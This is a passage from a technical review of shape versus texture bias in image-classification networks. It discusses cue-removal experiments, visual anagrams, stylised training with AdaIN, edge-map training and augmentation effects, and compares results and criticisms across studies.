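where ℓ is the score and δ_i the change that covers part i. If covering either wheel of a bicycle costs the "bicycle" score 2 points, covering both costs 4. A network that checks whether two wheels are joined by a frame need not obey this rule. In VGG-16 the two sides agreed closely for parts more than about 30 pixels apart, but in deeper and more accurate networks the agreement was weaker. Brendel and Bethge concluded that many ImageNet networks follow "at least in part" a BagNet-like strategy. Their evidence for this is good for VGG-16 and weaker for ResNet-50.

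### Removing one cue from photographs

Burgert and colleagues started from ordinary photographs and weakened one cue at a time. They used 800 pictures, 50 for each of sixteen everyday categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. Each picture came in its original form and in four altered versions:

- Shuffling the tiles of a 3×3 grid, each about 75 pixels wide, breaks up global shape.
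- Shuffling a 6×6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, breaks up local shape too.
- Bilateral filtering replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours that gives most weight to those nearby and similar in colour. It smooths out fine texture but keeps strong edges.
- Greyscale conversion removes colour.

Each of the twenty participants saw one version of every picture, so four people saw each version. The table gives retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. The standard ResNet-50 classified 95% of the originals correctly, so a retained accuracy of 80% means it classified about 76% of the altered pictures correctly.

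| | Type | Global shape broken | Local shape broken | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | convolutional | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | convolutional | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | convolutional | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
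| EfficientNet | convolutional | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| EfficientNet V2 | convolutional | 93% | 42% | 90% | 96% |
| MobileNet V3 | convolutional | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ConvMixer | convolutional | 92% | 44% | 82% | 89% |
| ViT | transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT | transformer | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| Swin | transformer | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP | transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

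People and every network in the table lose most when local shape is broken. People lose far less than the standard ResNet-50, but CLIP matches them on this measure, and DeiT and Swin come close. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture but depend mainly on local shape.

The 80% and 28% figures are not fully comparable, because the two alterations differ in strength. In the team's measurements, made at almost the same settings, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The network would presumably do worse if all the texture disappeared. A stronger filter would not solve this problem, because it would also damage the contours. Gaussian blur left only 35% of the texture, but it also left only 66% of the shape, compared with 80% of the shape for the bilateral filter.

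The sixteen broad categories also make texture look less important than it is for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Fine surface detail probably matters more for telling two breeds of dog apart than for telling a dog from a truck. Local shape still mattered more than texture overall. Averaged over all 1,000 classes, retained accuracy was 62% with texture smoothed and 24% with local shape broken. Local shape also mattered more in 88% of individual classes. The exceptions include corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, which all have a strong repeating pattern.

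### What the training recipe changes

When local shape is broken, retained accuracy is 28% for the standard ResNet-50 and 62% for a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, so the architecture alone does not cause heavy dependence on local shape. The modern recipe goes through the training set 600 times instead of 100, blends pictures together, blanks out rectangles and replaces the usual cross-entropy with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class, so it is unclear from this comparison which changes helped. One of its augmentations pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, which may give the network practice with pictures made of mismatched pieces. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training augmentations and test images could affect their results. Newer recipes also do not always help, since EfficientNet and MobileNet V3 did no better than the standard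 ResNet-50 on broken local shape.

CLIP, which was trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions, is the closest to people across all four columns taken together. Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions make a network's features more human-like. They may be right, but CLIP also differs from the standard ResNet-50 in architecture and amount of training data. DeiT, a transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet alone, is only three points behind CLIP on broken local shape, so captions can account for little of CLIP's result on that measure.

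### Medical and satellite images

The team then trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical and five satellite datasets, with only cropping and mirroring as augmentation, and compared them with networks trained on ordinary photographs. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that chance accuracy became 0 and accuracy on the original images became 1.

Breaking up shape hurt the medical and satellite networks less than it hurt networks for photographs. Removing colour greatly hurt most of the medical networks, which makes sense for skin lesions and stained tissue. The exception was chest X-rays, which have no colour. Smoothing the texture moderately hurt the networks for tissue slides and blood cells, but barely affected those for retinas and skin. It greatly hurt the satellite networks on all five datasets, probably because classes such as farmland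 and housing are largely defined by their surface pattern.

The architecture was the same throughout, so the type of cue a network relies on depends heavily on the images and labels it learns from. Starting from ImageNet weights also made the satellite networks up to 20% less sensitive to the loss of texture or colour, and up to 7% more sensitive to the loss of shape.

### Why BagNets succeed where shuffling fails

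BagNet-33 does well with patches 33 pixels wide, yet an ordinary ResNet-50 fails when a photograph is cut into tiles 37 pixels wide and the tiles are shuffled. The two results are compatible, because small patches can contain enough information for a network trained on nothing larger even if a network without that restriction learned to depend on more than they contain. But if ResNet-50 works even partly like a BagNet, a fall to 28% is still surprising.

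Differences in scoring explain a little of the gap. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if the right category received more than half the total probability. When they used the top-ranked category as the answer instead, retained accuracy with broken local shape rose from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet-50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXt V2, about level with people. The gap also remains when BagNets are scored on their first answer rather than their top five. BagNet-33 then reaches 80% of ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy, whereas shuffling leaves the standard ResNet-50 with an average of 24% on the same 1,000 classes.

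The artificial edges between tiles matter more. As a control, the team copied only the two-pixel-wide borders of the shuffled tiles onto the intact photograph.

| Retained accuracy | 4×4 borders only | 4×4 shuffle | 8×8 borders only | 8×8 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 81% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 87% | 84% | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 96% | 86% | 91% | 35% |

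For the standard ResNet-50, the borders alone account for 19 of the 45 points lost to the 4×4 shuffle and 46 of the 93 lost to the 8×8 shuffle. The control did not include a 6×6 grid, but edges could plausibly account for 40 to 50% of the loss there too. This estimate is rough because the borders also interrupt some real contours. Burgert and colleagues are right that edges do not explain the whole effect, but edges do make 28% a poor measure of how much the network depends on local shape. The two ResNet-50s performed about equally badly with the 8×8 borders, so the modern recipe's advantage on that grid is not simply due to better tolerance of grid lines.

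The similarity between 33 and 37 pixels is also misleading, because a BagNet's patches overlap and cover the whole picture, while the tiles do not overlap. A window 33 pixels wide fits inside a 37-pixel tile in only 5 × 5 positions. That makes 900 positions across the 36 tiles, out of 192 × 192, or 36,864, in the whole picture. About 98% of the windows would therefore cross a seam after shuffling, and BagNet-33 itself would probably do badly on such pictures. By the same calculation, about 65% of windows 9 pixels wide would stay intact. If the standard ResNet-50 relied mainly on features that small, it should have coped with the shuffle much better than it did, apart from the trouble caused by the edges.

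The rest of the disagreement is about the definition of texture. Burgert and colleagues treat fine, repetitive surface detail as texture, and their filter is designed to keep strong edges. It would leave a zebra's stripes largely intact, although Geirhos and colleagues' definition counts stripes as texture. A BagNet patch can contain stripes, fur or an eye. Both sets of experiments support the view that standard convolutional networks get much of their accuracy from features a few dozen pixels wide, but neither shows that those features are mainly surface patterns.

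### Visual anagrams

The 3×3 shuffle was supposed to test global shape, but people kept 97% of their accuracy on it. A tile 75 pixels wide can show a whole face or wheel, so the test provides little evidence about whether people or models use the overall arrangement.

The visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues are a much stricter test. An image generator that gradually turns random noise into a picture produces both members of a pair together. At each step, it estimates how to make one arrangement of the sixteen patches look like, for example, a wolf and the other like an elephant, then combines the two estimates. The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine animal categories. A network scores on a pair only if it names both animals correctly, so guessing would succeed on about 1 in 81 pairs, or 1.2%. A network that ignores the arrangement cannot do well by favouring one animal, because it would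 get the other picture wrong.

| Network | Training | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9, -17 and -33 | ImageNet labels | 3%, 1% and 6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 17% |
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 24% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | pictures without labels | 61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | pictures with captions | 78% |

A network might recognise the animal from the new patterns that form where rearranged patches meet. BagNets can detect patterns across these joins but still score close to chance, which counts against this possibility.

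ResNet-50's 17% is low but well above chance. If its two answers in each pair were independent, that score would correspond to naming about 41% of single pictures correctly, compared with 11% by guessing. Some of the failures may come from the pictures' unfamiliar style, as with line drawings, because they are computer-generated paintings on grey backgrounds. Style is less of a concern when comparing the two ViT-B/16s, which have almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76% and 75%) but score 24% and 78% on this test. High accuracy on photographs evidently does not require much sensitivity to arrangement. The caption-trained network also learned from a much larger collection of pictures, so its objective may not fully explain its higher score.

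Doshi and colleagues also tested whether the high scores depend on links between distant parts of the image. When they restricted each patch in the middle layers of DINOv2 to exchanging information only with patches at most one or two steps away, the score collapsed. When they let patches exchange information only with distant ones, the score barely changed. The same restriction to nearby patches had less effect on the label-trained ViT-B/16.

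Across all 86 networks in the study, the anagram score and the shape bias from cue-conflict images correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. A network can become more likely to choose shape over texture without getting much better at recognizing how parts are arranged.

### Shape in the hidden layers

All these tests measure a network's final answer, which may not use all the information in its earlier layers. To measure whether patches or their arrangement had more influence at each layer, Doshi and colleagues compared networks' internal responses to pairs of pictures. In ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made of the same patches produced more similar responses than two wolves made of different patches, at every layer up to the last. In EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained with captions, the two wolves produced the more similar responses in the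 later layers.

The decoding experiment by Hermann and colleagues, described earlier, found more shape information inside the networks than their classifications reflected. A classifier added to ResNet-50's last convolutional block identified the shape in 66.2% of cue-conflict images, whereas the network itself classified only 16.3% by shape. For AlexNet, the figures were 77.9% and 19.3%. ResNet-50 loses some of the shape information at the next step, which averages each filter's responses over all positions and so discards their locations.

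The gap between 66.2% and 16.3% overstates how much usable shape information the network ignores. The added classifier was trained on cue-conflict images labeled by shape, while the network was trained only on ordinary photographs and not specifically to favor shape.

The experiment also doesn't show what kind of shape information the layers contain. A classifier could predict "cat" from the outline of one ear. *Shape or Texture* (2021) argues that a single label per image cannot show how well a layer encodes an object's shape at each pixel, or whether it links that shape to the right category. The paper argues for reading out the shape pixel by pixel instead.

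## Training on stylised images, and whether shape explains the gain

If standard networks favour texture because texture is enough to classify ImageNet, then training on pictures whose texture is unrelated to their class should push a network towards shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in their 2018 study. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a random painting, kept the labels, and trained ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias rose sharply, and a second network, trained on both repainted and ordinary pictures, made fewer errors on corrupted images. They attributed the robustness to shape, because noise, rain and snow easily distort texture while an object's shape stays fairly stable. Other researchers have since varied shape and style separately to test whether shape was the cause.

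### How AdaIN repaints a picture

The style transfer behind the cue-conflict images adjusts the pixels of each new picture over hundreds of steps, which is too slow for a million pictures. Geirhos and colleagues therefore switched to adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), a faster method from Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. It has three steps:

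1. An encoder, made of the first few layers of a VGG-19 already trained on ImageNet, turns the photograph and the painting into feature maps. A feature map is the array of one filter's responses at every position.
2. For each filter, AdaIN shifts and stretches the photograph's feature map until its mean and standard deviation match those of the painting's map.
3. A decoder, a second network that roughly mirrors the encoder, turns the altered maps back into a picture.

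The formula for the second step is

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y)$$

where x is the photograph's map for one filter, y is the painting's map for the same filter, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions. Suppose a filter's response is 1 across the left half of the photograph and 3 across the right half, so the mean is 2 and the standard deviation 1. If the painting's map has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the new values are 6 and 14. The filter now responds more strongly everywhere, but the right half still exceeds the left, so the layout survives. Huang and Belongie give the example of a filter that detects a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high average response, AdaIN gives the photograph the same average, and the decoder adds the strokes without moving the objects.

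The older method matches Gram matrices, which record how pairs of filters respond together, while AdaIN matches only each filter's mean and spread. A setting called α blends the original feature maps with the altered ones, from 0 (no change) to 1 (full stylisation).

On the same graphics card, a picture 256 pixels wide took 14.19 seconds with the older method and 0.027 seconds with AdaIN. At those rates, 1.2 million pictures would take almost 200 days with the older method and about nine hours with AdaIN.

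### Stylized-ImageNet

The styles came from Painter by Numbers, a collection of 79,434 paintings on the data-science site Kaggle. For each ImageNet picture, Geirhos and colleagues drew a painting at random and applied its style once, at full strength. The result, Stylized-ImageNet, is the same size as ImageNet, and each painting was used for about fifteen training pictures on average. Because the paintings were chosen at random, the new texture is unrelated to the picture's class.

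AdaIN also differs from the procedure used to make the cue-conflict test images, so a network trained on its images could not raise its shape bias just by learning AdaIN's quirks. Both procedures still rely on the features of an ImageNet-trained network.

The team trained the patch-based BagNets on the new dataset to check that local texture was no longer enough to classify the images. The table shows the share of test images for which the correct label was among the model's top five predictions.

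| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Small patches are much less useful on Stylized-ImageNet than on ordinary photographs, but they still allow better accuracy than guessing, which would put the right label in the top five 0.5% of the time. AdaIN preserves the contours of an eye or a wheel as well as the outline of the whole object, so a network can do fairly well on the dataset by learning local shape.

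### Accuracy and robustness after stylised training

Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%, compared with 95.9% for people. The architecture was unchanged, so a strong preference for texture is not built into convolutional networks. The effects on accuracy and mean corruption error (mCE, where lower is better) were more mixed.

| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet | mCE on ImageNet-C |
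|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet alone | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The best-known result, a fall in mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, came from the network trained on both stylised images and ordinary photographs. It improved on thirteen of the fifteen corruptions, all but zoom blur and brightness, although it had trained on none of them. Fine-tuning it on ordinary photographs raised clean accuracy slightly above the baseline but reversed 4.5 points of the 7.4-point fall in mCE, and no single network had both the best accuracy and the best robustness.

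The network with the 81% shape bias was trained on stylised images alone, and its mCE is slightly worse than the baseline's, partly because it misclassifies 39.8% of unaltered photographs. Even so, its corruption error fell from 79.8 to 71.2 for Gaussian noise, but it rose from 74.7 to 88.8 for defocus blur and from 76.8 to 89.3 for JPEG compression. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain an unusual amount of fine detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges. If so, this way of recognising shape is fragile, because blur removes those edges.

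Results were similar for object detection, which means finding each object and drawing a box around it. On Pascal VOC, a standard test, a detector built on the fine-tuned network scored 75.1 out of 100, compared with 70.7 for one built on the baseline. A detector built on the stylised-only network scored 70.6, so a high shape bias alone did not improve detection either.

The comparison with the baseline is also uneven. All the stylised networks started from the weights of a network already trained on ImageNet, because this gave better results than starting from scratch. The stylised-only network then made 60 passes through its training set. The joint network made 45 passes through a set twice as large, and the fine-tuned network had the same joint training plus another 60 passes through ImageNet. The baseline had no extra training. More training could easily account for the gain of 0.6 points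 in clean accuracy. It is less likely to explain the fall of 7.4 points in mCE, but a fair comparison would need a baseline with the same number of extra passes through ordinary photographs.

The stylised-only network started as an ImageNet classifier, so its earlier training on ordinary photographs may help explain another result. Its top-five accuracy was 82.6% on ordinary photographs, whereas an ordinary network's was only 16.4% on stylised ones. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that shape features transfer well.

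### Edge maps and stylised edges

Stylisation removes the link between texture and class, but it also shows the network a wide variety of colours, contrasts and surface patterns. This variety alone might make the network robust, since a corruption also changes an image's appearance without changing its label. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tried to separate the two effects. If shape explains the robustness, training on images that contain shape but no variety of style should also make a network robust.

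Their main tool was the edge map, a black-and-white picture of contours that a neural edge detector extracts from a photograph. They also applied the styles of paintings to these edge maps. They then averaged each stylised edge map with its original photograph, which brings the natural texture back, and called the result a superposition. For another training set, they stylised photographs using other training photographs instead of paintings.

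The experiments used a ResNet-18 and 20 ImageNet classes, with 25,784 training pictures. Each network trained for 75 passes over its altered pictures, then for another 75 on equal numbers of altered and ordinary pictures. In the second stage, the team multiplied the loss on edge maps by 0.01, because a larger weight hurt accuracy on photographs. All the networks reached about 87% clean accuracy, so differences in clean accuracy cannot explain differences in robustness, though they partly can for Geirhos and colleagues' networks.

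The next table shows how often each network named the shape or the texture in 100 cue-conflict images. The shape bias is calculated from those counts. Corruption accuracy is the average share of correct answers over the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, so here higher is better.

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
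| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Superposition | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers, but corruption accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy rose from 61% to 68% under speckle noise and fell from 67% to 61% under frost. Adding painting styles to the edge maps raised corruption accuracy by almost ten points. Adding the photograph back raised it by another seven but cut the number of shape answers from 55 to 22. Styles taken from other training photographs worked nearly as well as paintings. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that variety of style produces the robustness, especially when the pictures still resemble photographs, and that the higher shape bias is mostly a by-product.

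The ranking by shape depends on the measure, however. The edge-map network gave more shape answers than the stylised network (46 against 34), but the stylised network almost never answered by texture, so it has the higher shape bias (94% against 75%). The rest of the table does not fit the shape explanation well even if avoiding texture is what counts. Three of the networks have shape biases between 90% and 94%, but their corruption accuracies differ by six points, and the most robust network has a shape bias of only 63%.

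Mummadi and colleagues also found that a standard network needs little retraining to change its behaviour. They froze all the filters of a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only the normalisation layers, which set the scale and offset of each filter's responses. Adjusting these layers on blurred pictures raised accuracy under Gaussian blur from 43% to 77%, though this is not a fair benchmark result, since the network trained on the corruption in the test. Adjusting them on stylised pictures raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. Both results suggest that standard training already produces many of the features a network needs for blurred pictures and for shape, but gives them little weight. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that hidden layers contain more shape information than the network's answers reflect.

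### How far the twenty-class result reaches

With 100 test images, a difference of twelve answers between edge maps and stylised photographs could be chance. On a set of 400 images, where the team could count only shape answers, similar networks gave 155 after training on edge maps and 144 after training on stylised photographs. The evidence that edge maps produce more shape answers than stylisation is therefore weak, and the order reversed in two of the other architectures. The comparison with ordinary training is much safer, since the ordinarily trained network gave only 63.

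The team repeated the main comparisons with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and a ResNet-18 with a different kind of normalisation, still on 20 classes. In ResNet-50, edge maps raised shape answers from 65 to 164 out of 400, while corruption accuracy fell from 58.0% to 52.2%. Stylised photographs raised shape answers to 141 and corruption accuracy to 78.2%. Edge maps alone did not improve corruption accuracy in any of these architectures.

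There is less evidence for larger numbers of classes. On 200 classes, the team compared ordinary training, training on stylised photographs, and training on edge maps followed by stylised photographs. In that order, the models gave 90, 273 and 337 shape answers out of 880, and their accuracy on corrupted images was 35.8%, 52.4% and 47.7%. Again, shape answers and robustness did not always rise together, but the comparison did not include training on edge maps alone, and nobody in the study trained on all 1,000 classes. The relative usefulness of shape and texture might change when a model has to distinguish many similar classes.

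A more basic objection is that edge maps are a narrow way to teach shape. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, point out that edge maps keep only edge information, which may not be enough when another object hides part of the shape. They also wrongly criticise the edge-map study for testing too few corruptions; its averages cover all fifteen. A network that has learned from thin, clean lines may also cope badly with noise, which creates false edges, and with blur, which removes real ones. The edge-map result therefore rules out the claim that any rise in shape bias brings robustness, but better recognition of global shape could still help, since cue-conflict images do not measure it separately from local shape.

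### Labelling a picture with both of its classes

Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, started from the view that a network needs both cues. Without texture it is hard to tell a lemon from an orange, and without shape a lion from a tabby cat. They used AdaIN at half strength to give one training photograph the texture of another, and labelled the result with both classes:

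$$\tilde{y}=\gamma\,y_s+(1-\gamma)\,y_t$$

Here y_s is the label of the photograph that supplied the shape, y_t is the label of the one that supplied the texture, and γ is 0.8. A chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon is labelled 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a network that gives these classes probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 has a loss of 0.80 on that picture, while one that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.50. To reach the lower loss, the network has to recognise the lemon texture as well as the chimpanzee. The method is mostly a data fix, since the pictures do not depend on the model in training, but the double labels also change what the network is trained to do.

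Li and colleagues' method raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.4% to 76.9% and lowered its mCE from 75.0 to 67.5. For the larger ResNet-152, mCE fell from 67.2 to 58.9. Unlike Geirhos and colleagues' joint training, the method lowered mCE without lowering clean accuracy. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues kept separate normalisation layers for ordinary and mixed pictures and used only the layers for ordinary pictures in testing.

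Doubling the length of ordinary training left ResNet-101's clean accuracy at the 78.0% baseline, so extra training does not explain the study's gain. Training on the same mixed pictures gave 78.0% with only the shape label, 77.4% with only the texture label, and 78.9% with both, so the difference came from the labels.

Li and colleagues ran the same comparison on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. ResNet-50 classified 23.8% of them correctly after ordinary training, 24.3% with texture labels, 27.9% with shape labels and 28.4% with both. Shape labels gave 3.6 points more than texture labels on the same training pictures, which is good evidence that learning shape helps with drawings. On ImageNet-C, however, they compared only the double-labelled networks with ordinary training, so the fall of 7.5 points could come from the labels, the variety of the pictures, or both.

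### Results since 2024

Golpayegani and colleagues also found that the effect of shape bias depends on the test. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations and tested the networks on seventeen sets of altered pictures. Networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on the five sets that change style, such as sketches and silhouettes, but worse on the twelve with noise, blur and similar damage. The style result is partly circular, because one of the five sets consists of the cue-conflict images that define shape bias. The result for noise and blur avoids this problem and contradicts the idea that a preference for shape protects against corruption. But it is only a correlation, and the augmentations differ in many ways besides their effect on shape bias.

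Two studies have extended stylised training to semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a picture. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness*, Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) divided street scenes into irregular cells and gave each cell the style of a different painting. Their robustness score is accuracy on distorted pictures as a percentage of accuracy on clean ones. It rose from 27.1 to 53.9 for a convolutional network with sixteen cells per picture, and from 32.5 to 57.8 for a transformer with four. Because stylised training lowered clean accuracy, dividing by it raises the scores a little, but the gains are too large for that to be the main reason.

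Among the study's networks trained on stylised images, shape bias and robustness tended to rise together. In other comparisons from the study, shape bias rose with little gain in robustness. When each picture had a single painting's style, as in Stylized-ImageNet, the convolutional network's shape bias rose by more than 30 points but its robustness stayed close to the baseline. Training on pictures with smoothed-out texture gave the highest shape bias of all but only a minor gain in robustness for that network. The shape measure favours this last method because it uses similarly smoothed pictures, but this does not explain the single-style result. The single-style result also suggests that variety of style within a picture matters for robustness, at least in street scenes.

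The other study, *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation* (Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues, 2026), trained networks on computer-generated driving scenes and tested them on near-infrared photographs. For one transformer, full stylisation gave both the best robustness and one of the highest shape scores. For the convolutional network on street scenes, the most robust version combined light stylisation with pictures made to look near-infrared. Its shape score was 0.39, compared with 0.43 for the same network without stylisation.

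In classification, stylisation still improves robustness, but simpler augmentations can do more. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) compared it with TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen simple change, such as a rotation or a shift in colour, to each picture. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-100, a set of very small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy was 48.8% with neither method, 62.3% with stylisation, 65.9% with TrivialAugment and 70.1% with both. Accuracy on uncorrupted pictures also rose in every case. Siedel and colleagues attribute the benefit of stylisation to shape but did not measure shape bias. Their results fit the variety explanation at least as well. So does the finding that training with plain Gaussian noise has matched or beaten stylisation on ImageNet-C. Milder changes to colour and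 sharpness also raise shape bias, so stylisation is not necessary for that either.

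## Cropping, colour, blur and the order in which images are shown

Geirhos and colleagues showed that new training images can make a network favour shape, but did not explain why ordinary training makes it favour texture. Hermann and colleagues looked for the cause in 2019. Texture might be easier for convolutional networks to learn whatever images they are trained on, or something about ImageNet and the usual way of training on it might lead them to rely on texture.

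### Letters made of letters

To separate these explanations, the team trained new AlexNets and ResNet-50s on images whose shape and texture conflict. Some networks learned to name the shape and others the texture of the same images, using from 5% to 100% of the training set. If texture were inherently easier to learn, the networks learning it should have needed fewer images or less training.

The cue-conflict images do not allow a fair comparison of shape and texture, because style transfer may have damaged one cue more than the other. Hermann and colleagues therefore also used Navon figures, in which a large letter is built from small copies of another, such as an H made of Ts. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. The two cues differ only in scale, and the best possible accuracy is the same for both. Pairing each of the 26 large letters with the 25 other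 letters, in five positions, gave 3,250 images, each rotated by up to 45 degrees. For the shape task, the team kept three of the small letters out of training and tested on large letters built from them.

On these figures, both networks learned shape at least as accurately as texture, and AlexNet did so with fewer images and less training. BagNet-17, which sees only small patches, learned texture better than shape, so the shape task seems to require features that span a larger area of the image.

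Hermann and colleagues concluded that texture bias comes from training on ImageNet, not from a built-in tendency of convolutional networks. But Navon figures look nothing like photographs, and in each task only one cue predicted the label. In ImageNet, both shape and texture predict the label, so a network that can learn either one alone may still favour texture. The experiment does show that these networks have no trouble learning shape when the labels require it.

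### Why random crops hide outlines

Random cropping, a standard part of training, contributes to texture bias. The usual procedure picks a rectangle that covers between 8% and 100% of the picture's area and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels. If the picture is square, the smallest square crop is about 28% as wide. A crop that small from a close-up of a cat might show an ear, a paw or only fur. The label is "cat" every time, and because many crops cut off the cat's outline, fur is a more reliable clue.

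Hermann and colleagues compared random crops with a fixed crop from the centre.

| Network | Shape bias, centre crops | Shape bias, random crops | Clean accuracy, centre crops | Clean accuracy, random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 37.5% | 28.2% | 50.7% | 56.4% |
| VGG-16 | 15.8% | 11.2% | 62.5% | 71.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.4% | 19.5% | 70.7% | 76.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 27.9% | 23.1% | 77.3% | 80.3% |

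Random cropping lowered shape bias and raised accuracy in all four networks. Increasing the minimum crop area in steps from 8% to 64% raised shape bias and lowered accuracy. All four networks favoured texture even with centre crops, so cropping explains only part of the texture bias.

### Colour distortion, blur and noise

Most photographs in the large datasets show well-lit scenes, whereas people see objects in all kinds of light. Hermann and colleagues therefore thought that more varied images might encourage shape recognition without stylised pictures. They tried six augmentations on ResNet-50, applying each to a random half of the training images. Gaussian noise had the largest effect, with a shape bias of 30.7%, followed by colour distortion (25.8%), blur (25.2%) and an edge-extracting filter (24.8%). Quarter-turn rotations and blanking out part of the picture made little difference.

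The team then combined the most useful changes. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

| Change added | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
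| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Augmentations on 75% of images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| 270 passes instead of 90 | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

(The paper gives exactly the same shape and texture figures for noise alone as for colour distortion plus blur, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.)

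The share of shape answers more than tripled, so the higher shape bias does not come only from worse recognition of texture. Colour distortion alone added 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on ImageNet-Sketch, perhaps because it turns some training pictures grey and many sketches have no colour. The later steps raised shape bias from 25.8% to 62.2% but added only 2.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch.

### The cost in accuracy and ImageNet's labels

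Clean accuracy fell by 5.5 points over the whole sequence. Hermann and colleagues suggest that texture is useful for predicting ImageNet's labels. Many of the dog breeds have similar outlines, so a network that relies less on the texture of their coats should confuse them more often. If so, some of the lost accuracy is due to the choice of categories, not to the network becoming worse at recognising everyday objects.

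Cropping may also explain much of the loss in accuracy. Small random crops show the network many different versions of each photograph, which discourages overfitting. Training ResNet-50 on centre crops instead lowered its accuracy by 5.9 points and raised its shape bias by 8.9 points. Colour distortion and blur together raised shape bias by 11.2 points without lowering accuracy. The loss therefore depends more on how a network comes to favour shape than on how strongly it does. Accuracy and shape bias can also rise together, as they tended to across 16 accurate architectures trained with the same settings.

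Labels are also unlikely to be the whole cause of texture bias, since networks that learned their features without labels still classified images mostly by texture after the team added a classifier.

### From infant vision to image filters

Human vision is also blurred, low in contrast and washed-out, but mostly in infancy. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, turned this development into a training schedule. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and fitted curves to sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity. Each pass through the training set corresponds to an age, and the curves set the strength of three filters at that age.

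For sharpness, the filter is a Gaussian blur with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{4\cdot(20/600)\cdot w}{100\,x}$$

where w is the picture's width in pixels and x is visual acuity, written as a fraction. An acuity of 20/600 means seeing at 20 feet what an adult with normal sight sees at 600. In a picture 224 pixels wide, σ is about 9 pixels at 20/600, 1.5 at 20/100 and 0.3 at normal adult acuity.

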